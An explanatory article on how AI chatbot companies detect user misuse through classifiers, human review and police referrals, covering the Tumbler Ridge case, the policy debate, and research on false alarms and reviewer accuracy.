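# Human review of flagged chatbot conversations as a way of detecting misuse

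## How a flagged conversation reaches a human reviewer

Companies that run AI chatbots scan users' messages for signs of misuse, such as plans for an attack, fraud, child abuse material or covert political campaigns. Software checks the conversations first and flags a small share for human reviewers, who read them and can dismiss the case, ban the account, send the case on for closer investigation or tell the police. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Microsoft (which sells access to many companies' models through its Azure cloud service) all use this kind of human review. People disagree about how much it can achieve, and much of the disagreement is about what the software detects and what the reviewer then sees.

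A flag marks a conversation or an account as possible misuse. Flags often come from a classifier, a model that scores text for signs of one kind of misuse and flags whatever scores above a chosen threshold. A complaint from another user or a tip from outside can also lead to a flag.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations in a day and 10 of them are real attempts at misuse. The base rate is then 1%. A classifier flags 40 conversations, of which 8 are misuse. Its recall, the share of real misuse that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 8 out of 40, or 20%. The remaining 32 flags are false positives, harmless conversations treated as dangerous. Somebody has to read all 40 to find the 8, and nobody reads the 2 that the classifier missed. So a good reviewer can make up for poor precision, but not for poor recall. Lowering the threshold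 might bring in the missing 2, at the price of more harmless conversations in the pile. (Real dangers are far rarer than one conversation in a hundred, which makes high precision much harder to reach.)

### From flag to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the process from detection to police referral. Suppose a ChatGPT user spends an evening complaining about a former employer, then asks when the security guards at an office building usually change shifts.

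OpenAI runs several kinds of detection in parallel. Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with the fingerprints of known illegal images. A blocklist is a list of items already identified as bad. For child abuse material, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and a classifier called Safer from the American non-profit Thorn. Hash matching and blocklists catch only items that have already been catalogued, but for child abuse material the catalogue is large. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), 12,614 of them came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for new material.

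A catalogue won't help with the question about the guards, so a classifier or a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers) has to pick up the signal from the wording. OpenAI's systems also analyse users' behaviour, and the company acknowledges that a message can look harmless on its own but be part of a worrying pattern across a long conversation or several conversations. As a separate safeguard, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with violence, but a refused request can still be evidence about the person who made it.

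Once the conversation is flagged, a trained reviewer reviews the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI includes this step because automated systems can detect a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. In the invented case, the earlier messages might show that the user is writing a heist film, or they might show three weeks of growing fixation on one manager. A classifier that scored only the last message would give the same result for both. Reviewers work inside secure systems, with limited access to user information and under confidentiality rules.

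The reviewer has to judge whether the user has broken OpenAI's policies and whether the user may commit violence. The two judgments can differ, because many people break the rules without endangering anyone, and a dangerous person may type nothing that the rules forbid. The reviewer can dismiss the film-writer's case or lower its priority. An unclear case goes on to more detailed human review.

If there are signs of serious real-world harm, the case moves to an in-depth investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria, which the post does not list. Such criteria are meant to ensure that different reviewers weigh the same factors. OpenAI reserves this stage for a limited subset of cases, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.

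Most enforcement involves only the company and the user. When OpenAI decides that a user has committed a bannable offence, it aims to revoke their access immediately. It may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal, and OpenAI then reviews the decision.

In a small number of cases, when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. It keeps its criteria flexible because a user may never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. In these referrals, the company passes on a user's details voluntarily rather than in response to a legal demand. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, along with 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. Referrals are no longer marginal by comparison, since OpenAI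 made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline to measure them by.

The April post has no figures, so it doesn't show how many conversations the software flags, how many people read them or how often their decisions are right. It also doesn't specify whether the reviewers are employees or contractors. Staffing matters because reading a conversation carefully in context takes time, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

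### What Anthropic, Google and Microsoft disclose

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's software in more detail than its human review. The classifiers are versions of Claude, each prompted or specially trained to detect one type of violation during the conversation. Some responses to a detection need no human decision. If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the system can automatically add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases Anthropic can stop Claude from responding at all. Measures against accounts range from warnings to termination. Anthropic writes that it combines automated systems with human review, but the post does not describe what reviewers see or what they can decide, and it does not mention the police. Anthropic does refer cases to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude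 Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two referrals within six weeks.

Anthropic bans so many accounts that it is doubtful a person reviews each decision. It banned 11.4 million between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 bans for the same months of 2025, and Anthropic reported 1.45 million for the half-year in between. At five minutes per ban, reviewing the latest total would take some 650 people working eight hours a day with no days off. Not all of these bans involve dangerous conversations, since Anthropic also bans people for breaching its terms of service or for using Claude from a country it does not serve. Most of the bans are probably automatic or close to it, so for many banned users, a person may first look at the case on appeal, if at all. In the same half-year, Anthropic received 398,000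 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every nine or ten appeals. That ratio can't be used as an error rate for all bans, because most banned users never appeal and those who do are not a random sample.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers read a subset of chats to improve the company's services, and people also review chats to address violations of its terms. Users can opt out of review for service improvement by turning off a setting called Keep Activity, but Google still uses their chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside service providers. This protects privacy, but a reviewer who has only the disconnected chat cannot check it against the rest of the account's history, which is the sort of context OpenAI's reviewers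 are supposed to use. In its passage on human review, Google does not explain how it traces a violation in a disconnected chat back to an account, or what a reviewer may decide.

Microsoft gives the most exact account of who may read what, though it covers business customers of Azure, not people chatting with Copilot. When its algorithms detect indicators of abuse, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and the model's answers for review. AI models review the sample by default, and humans do so "as necessary". Authorised Microsoft employees use secured workstations to retrieve individual items after a team manager approves the request. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, these employees are also located there. They have a narrower task than the reviewers OpenAI describes, which is to confirm or correct the automated classification under predefined guidelines.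 Notification and action follow once the abuse passes a threshold. Microsoft's data-privacy page mentions limits on the customer's access as a consequence, but not referral to the police.

Some Azure customers have no human review. Microsoft can approve a customer for "modified abuse monitoring", under which it neither stores prompts for reviewers nor has people read them, although automated review may continue. If the software detects severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to agree to human review, to reduce the customer's risk of losing access later. Microsoft does not give OpenAI access to prompts sent to OpenAI's models on Azure. The same request to an OpenAI model can therefore be read by an OpenAI reviewer, a Microsoft employee or nobody, depending on the service and the monitoring terms that apply.

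Microsoft gives less detail about its consumer products. In *Addressing AI and Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Risks*, it says that teams and automated systems watch for egregious abuse, that it uses a tool called PhotoDNA to hash-match images uploaded to Copilot, and that it may suspend accounts.

### Reviewers, investigators and raters

Reviewers take flagged cases from a queue and decide them one at a time. Investigators spend days or weeks building a case from many accounts and from evidence outside the chatbot, and try to work out who is behind the activity. An influence operation (a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who runs it) may consist of thousands of requests to translate a paragraph or write a short comment, and a reviewer could read any one of them carefully and find nothing wrong.

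OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is an example of the second job. The inquiry began with AI-generated posts on social media and led to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts originating in Russia and a supposed institute in Israel. The institute's website, which carried copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia, was part of the evidence, and reading a single chat would not have revealed it. OpenAI described this approach in an October 2025 threat report, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, as looking at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

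Anthropic's investigators work in a similar way. They compare signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in an account's activity, with typical use, and check the company's own data against outside reports. They also watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. Some of their leads come from software that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal a problem with an account even when no single exchange breaks a rule. Anthropic describes threat intelligence as a way of finding patterns that its existing detection systems might miss. In the example of the 1,000 conversations, reviewers never see the 2 missed cases because those cases don't enter the queue, but an investigator who starts from a forum post or another company's report might still find them. The work is slow, though, and better suited to finding organised groups that leave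 traces in several places than a lone person in a single long chat.

The two jobs are less distinct at the upper end of OpenAI's process, where an escalated case about one person gets its own in-depth investigation. That investigation still focuses on what the user might do rather than which organisation the user belongs to.

A third group, contractors who rate ordinary conversations so that the company can improve its model, also reads chats. News reports about "humans reading your conversations" easily confuse them with reviewers. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of these contractors to critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. They do not see usernames, and the replies they grade need not have been flagged. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its model. Because these raters judge the model's answers, they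 add nothing to a company's capacity for judging whether a user is dangerous.

### How threats of violence entered the process

At OpenAI, human reviewers could help only with the kinds of conversations that the company's systems were looking for. The company began publishing reports on malicious networks in February 2024 and had disrupted more than 40 of them by October 2025. In the spring of 2025, its investigations team was looking for problems like fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. At that time, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders began to receive strange emails from users who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, found that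 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it did not see how widespread the disturbing ones were.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on 26 August, the same month that the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. In it, OpenAI explained that when it detects users who are planning to harm others, it routes their conversations to a small team that can ban accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might refer the case to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, OpenAI was also searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents could get an alert if their child showed signs of planning to harm themselves.

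OpenAI's April 2026 post describing its escalation stages and structured criteria came days after Altman apologised to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had banned an account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and violence in the town followed. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* noted that the post mentions neither Tumbler Ridge nor any other specific act of violence associated with ChatGPT. The post therefore leaves unclear which of the steps it describes were in place when OpenAI banned the account and which the company added later. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has since promised a Community Safety Report for 2027.

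## Four views of what human review can do

Developers argue that their software cannot do without human review. Former staff, victims' families and Canadian ministers think OpenAI does too little of it and is too slow to call the police. Privacy advocates fear that companies will read and report too much. Others would rather companies put the effort into stopping dangerous answers before users receive them. People can hold more than one of these views, and OpenAI and Anthropic both spend money on review and on safeguards that act earlier.

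### Software misses intent and context

OpenAI has people review what its systems flag because software can miss intent and nuance. The company has particular difficulty with requests that may or may not be legitimate, sophisticated attempts to get round its safeguards, and people who keep trying to do so. In these cases, software alone would probably ban some novelists and miss some threats, so human review protects users from mistaken bans as well as protecting the public from dangerous users.

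Developers also argue that reviewers' rules can improve with experience. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, made this case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. She called police referrals "complex, challenging decisions" that set users' privacy against public safety. She wrote that OpenAI had revised its criteria some months earlier and would now refer the shooter's account to police, whereas in June 2025 it had only banned the account. That claim is hard to test because anyone reviewing the account again would already know what its owner did.

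The companies' investigators also argue that even a late discovery teaches them something. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases, including a likely task scam from Cambodia (fake paid work that ends up costing the victim money), comment spam apparently from the Philippines, and covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. OpenAI says that every operation it disrupts helps it better understand how people try to abuse its models, and that it uses this understanding to refine its defences. An investigator who finds one network after months of activity may therefore catch the next one sooner.

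This explains why a careful human reader could help, but it doesn't show that a reader with a long queue and a few minutes per case does.

### Too small, too slow and too cautious

Sarah, a former reviewer at OpenAI, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living, according to the Pulitzer Center. The Center criticizes the company's tiny review team for its limited capacity. If a team can't get through its queue, some conversations go unread, however good the reviewers' judgment is.

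Other employees objected to what happened after colleagues had read a conversation. In June 2025 about a dozen of them discussed the account of the future Tumbler Ridge shooter, who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. Some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, but the company decided against it, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. There may have been other such disputes. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) cites a second *Journal* article, from 2 May 2026, on employees who had raised alarms about failures to report violence.

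Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue, but it would not change the outcome when reviewers recognise a danger and their managers decline to act. For those cases, critics want someone outside the company to set or enforce the rule on when to act.

Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits alleging that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities after it had flagged the account, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts*. The moral argument is that if the company had read enough to ban someone for violent content, it had read enough to warn somebody. OpenAI replies that a ban and a referral have different thresholds, and that in June 2025 it saw no credible and imminent planning.

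Canadian politicians agree that OpenAI should not be left to decide alone, but differ over the remedy. After meeting the company's executives, Solomon said they had offered no "substantial new safety protocols". The justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not change. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wanted a legal requirement to report violent content to the police. The federal online safety bill, Bill C-34, does not include one, and the culture minister, Marc Miller, told her that the government preferred guidelines on reporting (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The bill would instead require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good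 ‘first step’*, 2026).

Miller has since defended the bill before a parliamentary committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) quotes him naming Tumbler Ridge among the consequences of online hate and calling for a "minimum basic standard" for platforms. He was speaking about online harm in general, so his remarks support outside rules but don't settle what a reviewer should have to report.

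### Private surveillance of intimate speech

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, published in the same month as the shooting, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist argued against lower reporting thresholds. He distinguished between what a chatbot writes and what its users write. A law can require a company to make its chatbot's health information more accurate, or to block certain topics, without requiring it to monitor anyone. A duty to report users requires the company to monitor what they type, and he warned that a low reporting threshold could lead to police investigations of innocent people, "or worse".

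Technology companies handle nearly everything people write, including text messages, e-mails and documents in cloud storage, and Geist thinks a disclosure standard for chatbots would presumably apply to all of it. A supporter of reporting duties could answer that an e-mail provider carries a message between two people, while a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product and may encourage or assist the user. Lawmakers could therefore limit the duty to chatbots, though Geist is right that a rule based only on what users write gives no obvious reason to stop there.

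Geist accepts that companies need to watch for danger and escalate some cases, and he concedes that in hindsight a report to the police would have done more good than a ban. But he would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. He was struck that Solomon needed a meeting with executives just to learn what the company's safety policies were. Geist would first make companies publish their standards for escalation, along with yearly totals of their disclosures to governments and police. If those standards looked too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

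Earlier critics focused on what happens after a company calls the police. Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, collected reactions to OpenAI's first announcement of the practice in August 2025. Many readers feared that armed officers would make a mental health crisis worse, and Al-Sibai noted that police had killed a man in such a crisis earlier that year. She also asked how OpenAI would protect people against swatting, in which someone poses as the victim and makes threats so that police raid the victim's home. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, pointed out that criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes and need confidentiality to do their work. A flagged conversation may therefore come from someone whose work involves discussing violence, or from an impostor.

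The AI developer and blogger Charles McGuinness cited Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about technology companies' cooperation with US surveillance as a reason to worry that a system built for imminent threats will expand under public or government pressure. Al-Sibai found the scanning hard to reconcile with Sam Altman's recent call for ChatGPT users to have the kind of privacy they have with a therapist, lawyer or doctor.

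Ari Cohn, lead counsel on technology policy at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, criticized the people who had blamed and sued OpenAI over the actions of unwell users, calling the monitoring an "entirely predictable course correction". His remark, like most of the reactions Al-Sibai gathered, was a short online comment, but it raises a real difficulty for the families and ministers. If a company is liable for every warning sign it misses, its safest course is to read more conversations and report more of them, whatever the effect on users who pose no danger.

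### Stopping the answer before it arrives

A chatbot answers in seconds, before a reviewer reads the exchange, so banning the user cannot retract a dangerous answer. This matters most where the model provides uplift, meaning help towards a harmful act beyond what the person could have managed without it. For example, the answer may supply knowledge that someone needs to build a weapon and doesn't have. It may add little for a man who already owns a gun, and in that case review is valuable because it gives a chance to warn someone.

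That is the argument for putting the effort into prevention. A developer can train the model to refuse, filter its answers as it writes them, or check who a user is before granting access to riskier abilities. Governments can also control dangerous materials, so that someone who gets past a company's safeguards cannot carry out the plan. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) proposed both kinds of measure against biological weapons, with classifiers built for that danger and a requirement that companies making synthetic DNA screen their orders. The screening would work even if the customer had used a chatbot that no company monitors.

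Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts most weight on what developers do in advance, though he doesn't reject human review and his company uses it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. He had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for slower progress in capabilities, to give risk prevention time to keep up.

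Anthropic has since acted on this reasoning. On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed in an essay that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which delayed some launches. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause. The same essay announced a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes. Johnson's article conflates the two decisions,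 but the six weeks apply only to training.

If Anthropic had thought reviewers could make up for weak classifiers, it could have released the models and hired more people to read flagged conversations. Instead, it accepted a commercial cost. This is fairly good evidence that the company does not rely on after-the-fact review to contain the misuse it expects from stronger models. The evidence is limited because Amodei did not specify which kinds of misuse the classifiers handled badly, or whether they missed dangerous requests or blocked too many harmless ones. Better classifiers would also help the reviewers.

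OpenAI has also tried to make the chatbot's answers safer by giving the model short summaries of safety-relevant context. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, this improved the rate of safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false statement in a summary could lead the model to treat a harmless user as dangerous. Still, the result weakens the claim that only a human can use context, since software can evidently use some of it during the conversation.

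### Where the views are compatible

When a chatbot refuses a request, human reviewers can still learn about misuse from the rest of the user's account. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. From this and other evidence, OpenAI's investigators inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

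Geist and the ministers agree more about disclosure than about reporting. Geist wants companies to publish their escalation standards, and writing sensible guidelines of the kind Miller prefers requires knowing what the companies do now. O'Leary also committed OpenAI to work on transparency about its reports to the police. A bigger review team would not necessarily make more referrals. With the same threshold and more time per case, reviewers might dismiss more harmless users as well as find more dangerous ones.

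Some of these views are harder to combine. A larger review team may make fewer mistakes, but it also means that more people read private conversations. Identity checks could make bans harder to evade. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released the shooter's name. But identity checks would also tie every user's most private questions to a verified name. Someone who wants less surveillance may therefore welcome better refusals and oppose identity checks, even though both act before any reviewer does.

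### Where they part

The most basic disagreement is over whether reviewers can tell which users are dangerous. Developers trust that context will show whether a user is making a threat or writing a story. The employees who wanted to call the Canadian police trusted their reading of the context more than their managers did. Geist's worry about low thresholds matters most if reviewers often mistake harmless people for dangerous ones. Reviewers' accuracy probably depends on the kind of misuse, because someone planning an attack may reveal anger or a target, while a request for technical knowledge can look the same whether it comes from a student or an attacker.

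A reviewer has only seconds to stop a dangerous answer, which is too little for any human queue, but may have months to warn the police about an attack. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 and the shooting took place the following February, so a faster review would not obviously have changed the outcome, though a different decision might have. The claims that review is too slow and that it is too cautious therefore need separate evidence.

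People also disagree about whether the harm from human review is acceptable. As Sarah's comparison with diaries shows, users lose their privacy and reviewers spend their days reading things that strangers never meant them to see. How much harm it does depends partly on accuracy. If reviewers must read a thousand private conversations to find one real danger, the case for enlarging the team is much weaker than if they must read ten.

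Finally, someone has to set the threshold for telling the police. OpenAI now sets its own and offers to develop best practices with governments and industry. Geist would first make it publish the threshold, Miller prefers official guidelines, and Sharma wants a legal duty. Better data could narrow this disagreement but not end it. Suppose one in fifty of the people a company refers to the police would have attacked someone. A minister and a civil liberties lawyer might agree on that figure but still disagree about whether to accept forty-nine needless police visits to prevent one attack.

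## How many false alarms reviewers face and how accurate they are

Dangerous conversations are so rare that even very accurate software will flag many more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. The ratio depends on a few rates that OpenAI and Anthropic don't include in their descriptions of the process, so all the numbers in the following example are assumed.

### An example with assumed numbers

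Suppose people have a billion conversations with a chatbot in a day and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier catches 90% of the dangerous ones and flags 0.1% of the rest, which gives 90 true flags and about a million false ones. Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days. So the company runs a second automated filter over the flags, which keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true flags and 10,000 false ones, or about 840 hours of reading a day, enough work for 105 people. If the reviewers recognise 80% of the dangerous conversations and pass on 5% of the harmless ones, they pass on about 65 dangerous conversations and 500 harmless ones.

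The classifier leaves 99.9% of harmless conversations unflagged, but only about one in 11,000 of its flags is correct. After the second filter, one in 124 of the remaining flags is correct, and after human review about one in nine is. Reviewers read about 155 private conversations for each dangerous one they find. Of the 35 dangerous conversations that go undetected, the classifier misses 10, the second filter removes 9, and reviewers dismiss 16.

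The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Hours of reading a day | Dangerous cases passed on | Harmless cases passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 840 | 65 | 500 |
| 1,000 dangerous conversations a day instead of 100 | 900 | 648 | 500 |
| Classifier catches 99% instead of 90% | 840 | 71 | 500 |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 90 | 65 | 50 |
| Classifier wrongly flags 1% instead of 0.1% | 8,340 | 65 | 5,000 |
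| Second filter keeps 5% of false flags instead of 1% | 4,170 | 65 | 2,500 |
| Reviewers recognise 95% of dangers instead of 80% | 840 | 77 | 500 |
| Reviewers pass on 0.5% of harmless cases instead of 5% | 840 | 65 | 50 |

The classifier's false flag rate has the greatest effect on the workload and on harmless users. If the classifier wrongly flagged a tenth as many conversations, the same staff could spend about 45 minutes on each case instead of five. More careful reviewers could protect harmless users just as well at the end of the process, but they would still have to read all 10,000 conversations first. The number of dangers found depends most on the reviewers' catch rate, because review is the weakest of the three stages, but even perfect reviewers would find only 81.

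A company usually can't reduce the share of harmless conversations it flags without also catching fewer dangerous ones. Suppose that with a higher threshold the classifier wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless conversations but caught only 70% of the dangerous ones. Reviewers would then pass on about 50 true cases and 50 false ones a day. Compared with the lower threshold, the system would miss 15 more dangerous conversations a day and put 450 fewer harmless people under suspicion. Whether that trade is worth making can't be settled by calculation.

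### Harmless conversations that look dangerous

The example probably overstates how well the second filter works. It assumes the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, but if the classifier wrongly flags a violent short story, the filter may well do the same.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports how well Llama 4, a language model from Meta, applied the rules of the social network Bluesky. On random posts, 30% of the model's flags were correct, compared with 87% on posts that had already drawn moderation. Much of the difference comes from the base rate, since the reported figures imply that about 2% of the random posts broke the rules, compared with 83% of the moderated ones. But the figures also imply that the model wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless random posts and about 70% of the harmless moderated posts. Harmless posts that attract moderation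 tend to look like violations, which makes them hard for a second filter to clear.

*Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) tested a second stage of filtering. A group of classifiers voting together caught 192 malicious conversations, missed 23 and raised 27 false alarms. Several language models then judged the flags. Depending on the model, they withdrew 11% to 59% of the false alarms and 2% to 54% of the correct flags. The false-alarm percentages are rough because there were only 27 cases, but even the highest is well below the 99% that the filter in the example withdraws. If that filter withdrew only 59%, reviewers would face about 410,000 conversations a day.

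The language models did not receive the 23 missed conversations in that test, although the same models recognised between 48% and 78% of them when used as classifiers. A second model may therefore be more useful for checking conversations the first one did not flag than for rechecking its flags, though it would add false alarms.

Flags on real chatbot users can also have low precision. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) includes a blind human audit of automatic flags for users who mistreat chatbots. Only 16.4% of one type of flag were correct, with an uncertainty range of about 9% to 28%. Mistreating a chatbot is surely much more common than planning an attack, so an equally accurate detector of attack plans would have far lower precision.

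### Counting what the software missed

A company can measure precision, the share of flags that are correct, from its reviewers' decisions. To measure recall, the share of misuse that gets flagged, people also have to read conversations that the software did not flag. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), two annotators read 5,000 software-project conversations that automated checks had not marked for review. Among the 4,800 that the model had labelled non-toxic, they found 4 toxic ones, or 0.083%.

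Randomly sampling unflagged conversations won't work for very rare dangers. In the example, the classifier misses 10 dangerous conversations out of nearly a billion, so reviewers would have to read about 100 million to find one.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a more practical method, used on a mental health chatbot called Ash. A language model searched 20,000 real sessions for suicidal thoughts and self-injury. Clinicians then read the 344 sessions that the model had flagged but the chatbot's own safety classifier had not, and confirmed 80 of them. They also read 600 random sessions and found such content in 6. Random sampling was feasible only because the content was fairly common, at about 1% of sessions. A company could search for missed threats of violence in the same way, but it would not find threats that both the language model and the classifier missed.

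### Rare targets

People often miss things they seldom see. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a bag contained a target. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets they missed rose fourfold when targets fell from 50% of trials to 1%. In the example's queue, about 0.8% of the conversations are dangerous, which is close to the lower rate in that experiment.

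Later studies have mostly confirmed the result. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched when a target was present in about half of trials and when it was much rarer, typically present in 2% to 5%. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity (how well people can tell a target from a distractor), but it made people much more reluctant to report a target. Their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before reporting one, shifted by 1.8 on a standardised scale where 0.8 is conventionally a large effect. Radiologists and security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices.

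Small studies in this analysis tended to report the largest effects, a sign of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller. But most laboratory targets are far more common than real dangers. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a phone game called Airport Scanner and found "disturbingly poor" detection of the rarest items.

It is less clear how much of this applies to reading. Most participants looked at a picture for only a few seconds, and some of their misses may have come from pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct a hasty answer. A reviewer who has five minutes and can reopen a case is in a better position than someone pressing a key every few seconds.

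Reviewers may also make the opposite mistake. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, they began to put more borderline items into it. People who got feedback after every answer became stricter instead. Reviewers seldom find out what users did after their cases were dismissed, so after a week without a real threat, a reviewer might start to treat angry jokes as threats. An experiment with queues of flagged text could show which tendency is stronger.

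If reviewers do miss rare dangers, the best-supported remedy is to plant known examples among the cases they review. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with a known target, followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the Ts in the original displays, with almost no extra false alarms. Airports already do something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. A chatbot company could add old, confirmed cases of misuse to the review queue, which would also help it estimate how many dangers its reviewers catch.

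But the planted cases have to resemble the real ones. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the matching kind had been planted. Practice on plans for shootings might do little to help a reviewer recognise a poisoning. Other remedies look weaker. Becker and colleagues list forced delays before answering among the remedies that failed, and studies disagree about whether a second reader helps. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute missed targets to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, reviewers' breaks may matter as much as their training.

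### Deferring to the software

A reviewer knows that software has already marked the conversation as suspicious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated output. People with this bias overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) measured the second kind of error with 450 members of the public in Germany. Each participant looked through 12 social media posts, 2 of them illegal, and chose the German legal provision that applied. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a short justification, which was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other. In that group, 86.7% of participants chose the correct provision when the suggestion was right, compared with 46.0% when it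 was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled people more when they were plausible and nearly correct than when they were irrelevant.

Another group saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. They did slightly worse when the AI was right, at 82.0%, though the difference could be due to chance. When the AI favoured a wrong provision, 74.0% chose correctly. They also took longer, a median of 236 seconds compared with 204. If reading time grew by the same proportion, the 840 hours in the example would become about 970.

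The participants were lay people choosing a legal category, and half of the suggestions they saw were wrong by design, so the percentages won't apply to trained reviewers. But the experiment suggests that how a company presents a flag affects the reviewer's decision. A label such as "attack planning, 94%" encourages reviewers to agree. The company could ask reviewers to record a judgment before they see the label, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance.

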